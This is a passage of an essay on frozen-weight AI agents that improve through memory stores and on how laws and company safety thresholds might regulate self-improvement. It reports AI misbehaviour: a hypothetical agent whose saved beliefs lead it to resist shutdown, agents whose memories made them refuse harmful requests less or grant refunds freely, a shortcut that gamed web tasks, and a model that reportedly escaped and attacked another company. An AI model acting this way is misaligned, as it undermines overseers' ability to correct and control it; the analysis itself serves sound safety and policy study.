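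Schuurmans then used this loop to imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules, and a universal one can imitate any other. One rule in this machine's table says that if it reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 0, moves one place to the right and switches to state B. He wrote a prompt for each state and checked that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B gave the right reply for every combination of state and symbol. This took 29 checks rather than 30, because one state does the same thing for both symbols. Since every step is correct, a run of any length is correct too.

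So fixed weights don't limit which computations a system can carry out, and new text in the memory can make it run a different program. But the proof doesn't show how well the system learns. Many very simple devices are universal if they have unlimited memory, and nobody expects them to improve with experience. Schuurmans wrote the program by hand, and the model only had to follow it. Even so, several other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not consistently follow instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

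*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without external memory or other aid, provided there is no limit on how much text it can write.

### Otto's notebook

When a frozen model with a growing store gets better at its job, its developer can truthfully say that the model has not changed. Whether that fairly describes the system depends on whether the store counts as part of it. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed the human version of this question by imagining Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Someone with a healthy memory would recall it, and we would say that she knew the address before she thought of it. Clark and Chalmers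 proposed what became known as the *parity principle*, which holds that if we would count a process as thinking inside the head, we should also count it as thinking outside. By that principle, Otto believed that the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook.

Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that notebooks and human memories behave too differently to count as the same kind of thing. People who have learned one list of word pairs find it harder to learn a second list that pairs the same words differently, because the old pairs interfere. A notebook holds both lists equally well. A category that includes notebooks would not help psychologists explain such effects.

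This is a good reason to doubt that Otto's notebook contains beliefs, but a safety rule doesn't depend on whether it does. Otto reaches the museum with the notebook and may not without it, so any assessment of what he can do has to include the notebook. An assessment of what an agent can do has to include its memory store for the same reason.

### How much agents gain from memory

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that saves its skills as short programs, was an early demonstration of adding external memory to a fixed model, in this case GPT-4. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that it found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and that its progress levelled off without the skill library. They also moved it to a new world with its library but none of its possessions, and it completed unfamiliar tasks that the earlier agents could not. Another agent, AutoGPT, also improved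 when given the library.

Suzgun and colleagues tested their curated memory on puzzles and examinations. In the Game of 24, the player has to combine four numbers to make 24, as in 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a short program to try every combination, saved it, and reused it for almost every later puzzle. The middle column of the table shows the effect of the new system's instructions without any memory.

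| Model and test (% correct) | Ordinary prompt | New instructions, empty memory | New instructions, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME mathematics 2020–24 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graduate-level science | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o, engineering | 53.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

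Memory raised GPT-4o's score in the Game of 24 by 80 points but did not improve its engineering score. Claude kept doing the puzzle's arithmetic without writing a program, so it had none to save. On the AIME exam, more than two thirds of Claude's improvement came from the instructions alone. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on one AIME exam with memory than without, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to weak models filling their memories with faulty solutions. A memory store seems to amplify what a model can already do, so the same store may become more powerful when the developer replaces the model with a stronger one.

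EvoLib, a system from Microsoft, puts more work into what it keeps. The company's article about it, Microsoft's *EvoLib*, warns that "memory alone is not learning", since a growing archive makes the useful parts harder to find. Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, describe how the system extracts skills and insights from its attempts, merges similar ones, and scores each entry by how much it helps. If solutions written with an entry in view score 0.6 on average and those written without it score 0.4, the entry earns

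$$\log(0.6) - \log(0.4) \approx 0.41$$

for that task. EvoLib averages these scores over many tasks and chooses high-scoring entries more often. An entry that helps with many kinds of problem therefore displaces one that helps with a few. That is sensible engineering, but it also means that the system selects for general lessons, which are the ones a task limit is supposed to keep out.

OpenAI's o4-mini solved 62.8% of a set of planning puzzles without memory and 72.8% with EvoLib, seeing each puzzle only once. Storing complete records of past attempts, without extracting any lessons, reduced the figure to 39.4%. On mathematics and programming tests, EvoLib went through the same problems several times, so a fairer comparison is with a model that makes many attempts and picks the best. EvoLib scored about three points higher than such a model in competition mathematics (77.4% against 74.2%).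 It graded its own work throughout, without access to correct answers.

### Memory in automated research

None of those tasks was AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents get better at building machine-learning models from one project to the next. Five agents with fixed weights, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results throughout the series, while another started afresh on each problem.

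The main measure rewards good solutions that arrive early. If $r(t)$ is the score of the best solution found by time $t$ and $B$ is the time allowed, the agent's result is

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r(t)\,dt$$

An agent that reaches a score of 80 after 6 of its 30 minutes and never improves on it gets 64, while one that takes 15 minutes to get there gets 40. By this measure, all five agents did better with memory, with gains ranging from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. But the advantage shrank over time. The agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through and by 1.2 at the deadline. Only two of the five were still ahead by then, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly lower with memory than without.

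Much of the gain may come from a quicker start. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with memory. The measure assigns a score of zero to the time before that solution, so if the solution scored about 80, the earlier start alone would add about 25 points. Reusing old code would be enough to produce this effect. When Qin and colleagues gave agents only the written insights from earlier tasks, the agents searched differently, but their final results did not consistently improve. Most comparisons are based on a single pair of runs.

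This is still a form of improvement at improving. Time is a major constraint on research, and an agent that reaches the same result in half the time can run twice as many projects. On the artificial problems in the study, memory also tended to help more on later tasks than on the first. The evidence does not show that memory lets an agent reach results it could not have reached starting fresh.

### When memory makes agents worse

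Published gains may also depend on favourable conditions. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of two well-known memory systems on web-based tasks, using GPT-5-mini. They ran each experiment three times, whereas earlier work had usually relied on a single run. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. On one set of 180 tasks, it widened the gap between the best and worst runs from 4.4 points to 7.8, because an early accident affects what the agent writes down, which then affects everything the agent does afterwards.

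The order of the tasks mattered more. The tasks in the WebArena benchmark happen to run roughly from easy to hard. In that order, a system called ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which is within the range of chance. Real users do not sort their requests by difficulty, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the rate by 4.5 points.

Some of the stored lessons were bad. The agent could only use a browser, but it kept saving advice to use programming interfaces. When a map site was slow to load, it estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe, ignoring roads. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method and used it more and more. Ye and colleagues gave the system the true result of every task, so mistaken self-grading is unlikely to be the main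 problem. Better information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss.

EvoLib appears more robust, since it beat Dynamic Cheatsheet by nine points when the planning puzzles came in random order. But those puzzles have clear goals, while the web tasks are often ambiguous. In one web task, a user with a jaw problem asked a shopping site's agent to "show me something" that would help. The expected answer was a mouth guard, but the agent recommended a dentist, failed the task, and saved a lesson about gathering details before giving medical guidance.

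### Cases without expertise

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that agents of this kind have a deeper limitation, and compare them to the novices in a study of physics students. The novices grouped problems by surface features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principles, such as the conservation of energy. On this view, an agent that only adds to its store remains a "frozen novice", even if its notes are better organised.

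*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that had to check the statistics in a research paper. Its memory supplied a successful earlier case about the same paper, but the task in that case was to compare the paper's methods with its code. The agent followed the context the two tasks shared, left out key calculations, and scored 0.333 out of 1.

Xu, Dai and Zhang support their argument with a theorem. Suppose a field has $k$ basic concepts, and each task combines two of them, so there are $N = k(k-1)/2$ possible tasks. The store contains solved examples of $n$ of these. The agent gets those right, and on the others its accuracy is at most $\bar{\alpha}$. Its overall accuracy is then at most

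$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\alpha}$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If $\bar{\alpha}$ is 0.6, the agent needs at least 3,713 stored examples to reach 90%. A learner that works out the underlying rule and keeps it in its weights may need far fewer examples, because the number depends much more on how complicated the rule is than on the number of pairs.

The theorem holds only while the model cannot work out the rule from its notes. If it can, $\bar{\alpha}$ rises, and once $\bar{\alpha}$ reaches the target accuracy, the store needs no minimum number of examples. GPT-4o did roughly this in the Game of 24, where one stored program solved nearly every puzzle, including new ones. Xu, Dai and Zhang accept that stored rules and programs can generalise, and they have not tested a leading model against one that updates its weights. They still argue that the ability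 depends on the entry, and they propose testing agents with and without their notes to show how much the model itself has learned. An agent with fixed weights will always show no learning by the model itself, and a safety assessor should find that reassuring only if the agent will have to work without its notes.

The limitation has led several researchers to recommend combining the two kinds of learning. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose a model that uses a long-term memory to adapt quickly. Occasionally, away from its users, the system would replay its stored memories and train the useful parts into the weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang propose a similar design and add safeguards: a record of where each lesson came from, saved versions of the model to return to, and tests that block an update if performance drops. If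 the design works, it will probably be more capable than memory alone. But it would defeat the purpose of freezing the model, because deleting a note would no longer delete the lesson, and the retrained model would write all the later notes.

### Beliefs that change what an agent values

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed values, because an agent's beliefs determine which things its values apply to. He gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. The child may have cared about animals all along, and only a belief has changed.

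An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people could undergo a similar change. For example, it might conclude through reasoning that AI agents are a type of person and save this as a note. Every later session that retrieves the note would start from that conclusion. The agent would then have a reason to protect other agents from harm, perhaps including being shut down, even though it has had no further training. Herd also expects that an agent could gradually make its values more consistent by reflecting on them and saving the results, and that the outcome would be hard to predict.

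The argument depends on how much weight a model gives to its notes. A person who reads a strange claim in an old diary may dismiss it, and training could make models similarly sceptical. Herd's evidence is thin and mostly anecdotal, such as reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He called for experiments, and later ones support part of his claim. The coding agent and the customer-service agent both had fixed weights, yet the first became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after storing its own strategies, and the second started giving refunds freely. Those experiments show that the agents' behaviour changed, but it is less clear that they had come to value anything new.

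Herd supports preventing agents from learning beliefs that shift their values, but questions whether anyone can neatly separate these from useful beliefs. "Reports go in this folder" is clearly harmless, while "agents are people" clearly bears on an agent's values. "Customers who complain usually deserve a refund" could be either kind, depending on what the agent does with it.

### Keeping a store to its task

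Developers could try to restrict the store itself, and there are four obvious ways to do it.

One option is to give each task a separate memory store. Suzgun and colleagues suggest dividing memory by subject, partly to stop errors from spreading. The loss in performance depends on how closely related the tasks are. EvoLib did worse with a separate library for each problem than with a shared one, and the gap grew as it used more compute. But in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent that inherited the memory of a user with very different tasks, and kept updating it, did about as well as one that built its memory from nothing, so keeping those two users' memories separate would have lowered performance little.

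Jaiswal (2026), in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, describes the kind of lesson that separate memory stores are meant to block. His research agents shared memories across six machine-learning tasks, which in preliminary results helped on four tasks, made little difference on one and hurt on another. While training a small language model, the agents learned to enlarge the model first and only then slightly relax the techniques that keep it from memorising its data. They later applied this lesson to an image classifier, where they had to relax a different technique. Separate stores would have kept the lesson from reaching the image task, but an agent could still arrive at the same general strategy within each store, or leave it in a code comment that agents on other projects will read.

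A developer could also allow facts but forbid procedures. This would exclude useful entries, such as the program that was GPT-4o's most valuable entry in the Game of 24. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because any competent reader will take a fact such as "The last nine successful runs enlarged the model first" as advice. A record of a past case is also a fact, and a reader can draw a method from it by analogy. The story of the general and the fortress, for example, can suggest a way to treat tumours, although it contains no instructions for doing so. In Schuurmans's construction, the same dictionary holds the data and the program, which differ only in how the system uses them. The rule would also allow Herd's worrying note about agents being people.

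Expiry dates would limit how much an agent can accumulate. If every entry disappears after a month, the agent has to rediscover whatever it still needs, and it loses lessons it seldom uses, such as how to close the accounts at the end of the year. Many systems use a less strict form of expiry. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) describes MemoryBank as letting memories fade with time but preserving the more valuable ones. A general strategy is useful in every task, so it is likely to outlast narrower entries. Even under a strict limit, an agent could copy an old entry into a new one before it expired, and a successor model trained during that month would keep what it had learned.

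Human review of entries is the most flexible of these measures and the slowest. Besides enforcing task limits, it can catch entries planted by attackers. In a simple model from Xu, Dai and Zhang, each outside document has the same small chance of leaving a harmful entry in the store. If that chance is one in a thousand and nobody checks or deletes anything, the probability of at least one harmful entry reaches 63% after a thousand documents. Reviewers could catch many such entries, but they would have more trouble with a sensible-looking lesson that is wrong or too broad. To spot the problem in the note about the haversine formula, a reviewer would need to know that the site had its own route planner and that the task expected the agent to use it. A reviewer can also recognise a general strategy and approve it anyway, because advice such as "test one change at a time" is as good for repairing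 a payroll system as it is for developing AI.

### Reading, copying and erasing

These measures work poorly as a boundary between kinds of learning, but a text store is easier to inspect and undo than changes to weights. People can read it, search it, compare versions, and delete a single line. Ye and colleagues found the haversine problem by reading the agent's memories, which would have been impossible if the lesson had been in the weights. Erasing the whole store returns the agent to the system that evaluators tested before release, provided the agent has not left notes elsewhere, but anything it has already built or sent will remain.

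A memory store also makes it easier to test whether an agent has become better at improving. A tester can give the same fixed model a copy of its memory from January and then a copy from June, so that only the text differs. If the model does better with the June copy, the tester can remove one entry at a time, leaving the others in place, to find out which ones are responsible. This could take many runs, because entries may work only in combination.

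The advantage holds only if the store is text. Dorovatas and colleagues list several alternatives that save a model's internal activity or learned lists of numbers, which can be more compact and quicker to use. A developer who used one could still copy or erase the store separately from the model, but nobody could read it.

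## Rules and safety thresholds that need a line

Legislators, AI companies and groups of scientists have written rules that either depend on telling self-improvement from ordinary learning or avoid the question by regulating something else. To compare these rules, suppose a company sells a coding agent that repairs bugs. The agent saves notes on what worked and reads them before later repairs. Every Friday, the company retrains the agent's model on the repairs that passed its customers' tests. Most of the customers sell insurance or run shops, but one develops AI models.

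### Bans on the act itself

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed the resulting statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* prohibits AI systems from copying or improving themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the company could not avoid it by calling each Friday's model a new product.

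The Friday retraining appears to comply with the red line, because people designed it and start each run. The notes appear to violate it, because the agent writes them without asking anyone and repairs bugs better as a result. Taken literally, then, the red line permits a change to all the model's weights but forbids a note such as "run the tests before editing". An engineer who switched on the note-taking feature has arguably approved every later note, but by the same reasoning, an engineer who switched on a system that redesigns its own training and never looked at it again would have approved every redesign. Requiring approval for each change would solve this in principle, but people who have to approve hundreds of changes a day will stop reading them.

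Self-replication is easier to police than self-improvement. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorized self-replication as an example of a behavioural red line. An inspector who finds a model's weights on a server where nobody put them has found a violation. Self-improvement leaves no comparable evidence, because a better agent may differ from a worse one by only a few lines of text.

Under a later IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. This is sensible, because a developer knows far more about its agent than any inspector does. But the developer would still need to know which changes count as improvement before it could show that none had occurred.

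Other proposals name recursive self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) wants countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. He does not define the term, and "limit" could mean less of it, slower progress, or closer supervision. Reason magazine reported in November 2026 that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A ban on any AI that helps to build better AI would cover the coding agent as soon as the customer that develops models used it, while a ban on only AI that works without people would cover almost nothing that companies do now.

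The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is trying to supply the missing definition. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a system that can improve "its own architecture, training process, or underlying code", becomes "meaningfully more capable", and uses the improved version to make further improvements in a compounding loop. The Friday retraining changes only the weights, so on a literal reading it fails the first condition. It meets the last one at least in part, since each week's improved model produces the repairs that train the next. The company would need repeated swap tests to learn whether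 the gains compound, and "meaningfully" sets no minimum gain. The institute acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause, and one aim of its project is to identify such signals.

### Lines drawn by ability

A rule can be based on what a system can do, regardless of how it learns. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill of this kind in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of people across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The trade publication MeriTalk adds that the ban also covers dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, which a system could have without being superintelligent.

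The definition covers systems that could "easily be modified" to reach the human standard as well as those that already reach it, so how the agent learns about insurance software can affect whether it is lawful. Suppose the agent falls slightly short of the standard on Thursday and the company expects Friday's retraining to close the gap. The Thursday model is then easy to modify, at least for a company with the data and computers ready, but it may not be for a hobbyist with a copy of the weights. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and to apply its definition a regulator has to predict what further learning would do to the system and decide how much money and skill still count as "easy".

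The largest AI companies set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

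*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist", although models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. The essay also objects to who decides whether a model has reached that level. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but none tested self-improvement.

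The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set similar thresholds. One applied to models whose use had accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and another to models that could fully automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

Under all these company thresholds, the agent that repairs bugs for insurers can learn freely. It would matter only if it, or a model like it, greatly sped up AI research. This avoids nearly all false alarms. However, the thresholds are reached only at the end of the process that people worry about, so a company could run a weak loop of compounding self-improvement for months without reaching them.

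### How Anthropic's threshold moved

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history of such a line. From March 2025, it had separate thresholds for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

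Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the old one, it would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger. The new policy allows more flexible responses. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

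Anthropic's current threshold, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), can be met in either of two ways. The company's models could become able to "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company could also "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, where automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely to follow.

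Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at the doubled rate brings an 81-fold gain ($9^2 = 81$). This is a much higher threshold than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

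Anthropic changed its definition of a normal rate of progress within a few months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, compared progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Since July, progress also has to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. If, hypothetically, the expected rate is 10 points a year on some index and the fastest earlier rate was 13, a company improving by 22 points a year would have been over the threshold in April and under it in July. The July version also requires that further acceleration "seems likely", while the April version required only that it "could" follow. Both changes may be improvements, since a company shouldn't mistake an ordinary good run for automation, but Anthropic was changing a threshold that it has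 to follow itself.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, contrasts this with the document that accompanied Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing. In that document, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the determination in the filing rests on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress.

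Zinner defends the use of expectations because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is finished. According to the filing, Anthropic has in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders find forecasts even harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts.

Even measuring the acceleration is hard. Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on access to the private version, agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean toward thinking that the company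 had not crossed the threshold by then. No available method can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. The measurement also requires a comparison with a world in which AI gave no significant help, which nobody can observe.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to publish risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone.

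OpenAI has had similar trouble with the cybersecurity part of its framework. In July 2026 one of its models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had to explain how its Critical threshold worked if this did not meet it. When OpenAI assessed a later model, it said it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities. An improvement in a model's ability to improve is much easier to miss than a computer break-in, which people can see.

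### Asking for information

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a U.S. House bill from August 2026, avoids most of these problems because it doesn't forbid any kind of learning. The term "self-improving" appears only in its title. The operative text concerns a system's ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research" on AI, and how much the developer used AI to build the system under evaluation.

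The bill works through the voluntary agreements under which federal evaluators test frontier systems before release. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, any measure it already keeps of AI's part in the work, an estimate of how much AI did "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. The evaluation would also have to test whether the new system can do AI research by itself. Rep. George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Pat Harrigan, a Republican. His office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

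If the coding agent counted as a frontier system, its developer might report that the agent had written every repair in the training data and that people had read 1% of them. This would look alarming for a harmless product, but it would lead to another question at most. The evaluators would also learn whether the agent could do AI research, regardless of what its developer had trained it to do. The bill's weakness is its limited coverage. A developer that signs no agreement discloses nothing under it, and a model that a company uses internally and never submits for testing escapes evaluation. The bill also leaves open whether an agent that changes every Friday needs a new evaluation each week.

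### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device regulators faced a related problem years ago. Software that looks for tumours on scans can improve with training on more scans, but the US Food and Drug Administration approves a particular product, and a significant change normally requires a new application. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the product. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without applying again. A plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds as many tumours in a test set kept out of training.

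The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act (2024) includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so learning in use is not suspicious in itself. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, need a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

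Both laws make someone fix the task class beforehand, as the term "task-specific" requires. A tumour detector has an intended use, and an inspector can compare each new version with the plan. The coding agent would probably fall outside both laws, since it is not a medical device and repairing software is not in itself one of the Act's high-risk uses. If a legislator extended the method to it, the company could file a plan to "retrain weekly on successful software repairs, subject to these tests". Each week's model would comply, including one that had become excellent at repairing the code that trains language models. A plan limited to insurance software would describe the training data accurately but not its effects, since the experiments on transfer give no reason to expect those effects to stay within insurance. The plan could also set a maximum score on a test of AI research ability,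 but the company would then be agreeing to a limit on ability, and the description of the learning would matter much less.

A plan's tests also have to cover drift. The agent that began granting refunds freely after a single good rating would have passed any plan that tested only for customer satisfaction.

### A cap on what a system can become

A more mathematical proposal limits every system that an agent could turn itself into. It comes from *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. An agent choosing its own modifications judges them on limited evidence, so a change can raise its score on that evidence and still make it worse at learning.

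A simple example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two groups according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign up to $d$ times, so it can sort any $d+1$ points in every possible way. That number is the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. Suppose the learner may raise the degree whenever this improves its fit. With 20 examples it can go up to degree 19 and fit them perfectly, even if the groups were assigned by coin toss. Its perfect score is then no evidence of how well it will sort the next point.

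Let $\mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}$ be the collection of all the rule sets $H$ that an agent could arrive at by following its own policy for self-modification. The theorem is that the agent's learning remains reliable if and only if there is some finite $K$ such that

$$\mathrm{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}} H\Big) \le K$$

Here, "reliable" means that for any source of data, a known number of examples is enough to get, with high probability, as close as one likes to the best rule available. This depends on the union of the rules in all versions of an agent. Each version might contain just one rule, and so have no flexibility, while the versions together could fit any data. Checking each version separately would miss this problem.

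Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a procedure with two gates. Before testing begins, the developer fixes a family of rules with a VC dimension of at most $K$. A modification passes only if the modified agent stays inside that family and its error on $n$ separate test examples is lower than before by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Here $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having, and $\varepsilon$ allows for chance:

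$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being misled. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$, so the process has to end. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 points, the agent can make at most ten accepted changes. Few proposals for controlling self-improvement come with a guaranteed stopping point.

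The assumptions fit a chess-like problem better than a general model. The examples must be independent draws from a source that never changes, but a coding agent's customers and their software change all the time. The Friday retraining also selects examples by whether the agent succeeded, and Wang and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail when selection depends on the answers, unless the developer corrects for this. The main proofs vary one part of the agent at a time, but this agent changes its weights and notes together, so the cap would have to cover every combination of the two. The gates must also be out of the agent's reach or subject to the same cap, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting them.

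The number of test examples required is also impractical. For ordinary neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Ignoring constants, a model with ten billion weights would need about a hundred trillion test examples to bring $\varepsilon$ down to one percentage point. A frozen model with a notebook would need fewer, but still too many. If the notebook holds one megabyte, it can have at most $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ different contents, so the system's VC dimension on yes-or-no questions is at most 8 million, and the same formula gives about 80 billion examples. These are worst-case figures, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks usually learn far better than such bounds predict.

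The theorem is about flexibility, not ability, which is a more basic problem for a safety rule. A network's VC dimension is the same before and after training. The Friday retraining never takes the network outside the set of rules its design allows, so every new version would pass the capacity gate, even one that had learned to run an AI laboratory. A model with a notebook that could grow forever might fail the gate, because a fixed model with unlimited memory can run any program, but any real disk has a limit.

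The theorem may be more useful for keeping systems correctable. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* points out that safety training and human feedback also depend on the agent's ability to learn. If an agent modifies itself until it no longer learns reliably from a limited number of corrections, its developer can no longer correct it. A cap could protect against that, though it would not determine how capable the agent becomes.

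### False alarms, missed cases and inspection

Each approach makes a different trade between stopping harmless learning and letting dangerous improvement through.

| Approach | False alarms on ordinary learning | Missed cases | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Many, since a useful note already improves the agent | Any self-improvement that people approve | Signed approvals, but not how carefully anyone read the changes |
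| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Many under a broad definition | Most current practice under a narrow one | Little until someone defines the term |
| Ban on superintelligence | Few for specialised systems, possibly many for general ones | Rapid improvement below the human level | Present abilities, but "easily modified" only roughly |
| Company research thresholds | Few | Acceleration below the limit, or noticed late | The pace of progress, with access to private data |
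| Monitoring Act | None, because it forbids nothing | Developers without agreements and models kept internal | Records and estimates, on request |
| Changes agreed in advance | Few if the plan is broad | Gains in AI research ability that the plan never mentions | Whether each change matches the plan |
| Cap on capacity | None while the network and its memory stay within the cap | Any gain in skill under the cap | The size of the system, but rarely its true capacity |

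Signatures, documents and file sizes are the easiest things to inspect, but they reveal little about whether a system has become better at building AI. Tests of AI research ability, which the Monitoring Act would require, measure this more directly, but they also catch models that learned the skill by repairing ordinary software. That is an advantage for people worried about runaway progress but a problem for people who want to leave ordinary learning alone, because the tests draw the line based on what a system can do instead of how it learns.

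### The case for arbitrary lines

People who favour regulation can fairly reply that much of the law deals with categories that have no sharp boundaries. People don't mature overnight at eighteen, and a driver just over the legal alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but legislators still choose a number because people need to know what the rule requires. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about words in 1958, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, and it is still useful against them even if it may or may not cover bicycles. Similarly, an agent that redesigns its own training unsupervised is clearly improving itself, and AlphaZero is clearly doing something milder, even if the coding agent is hard to place.

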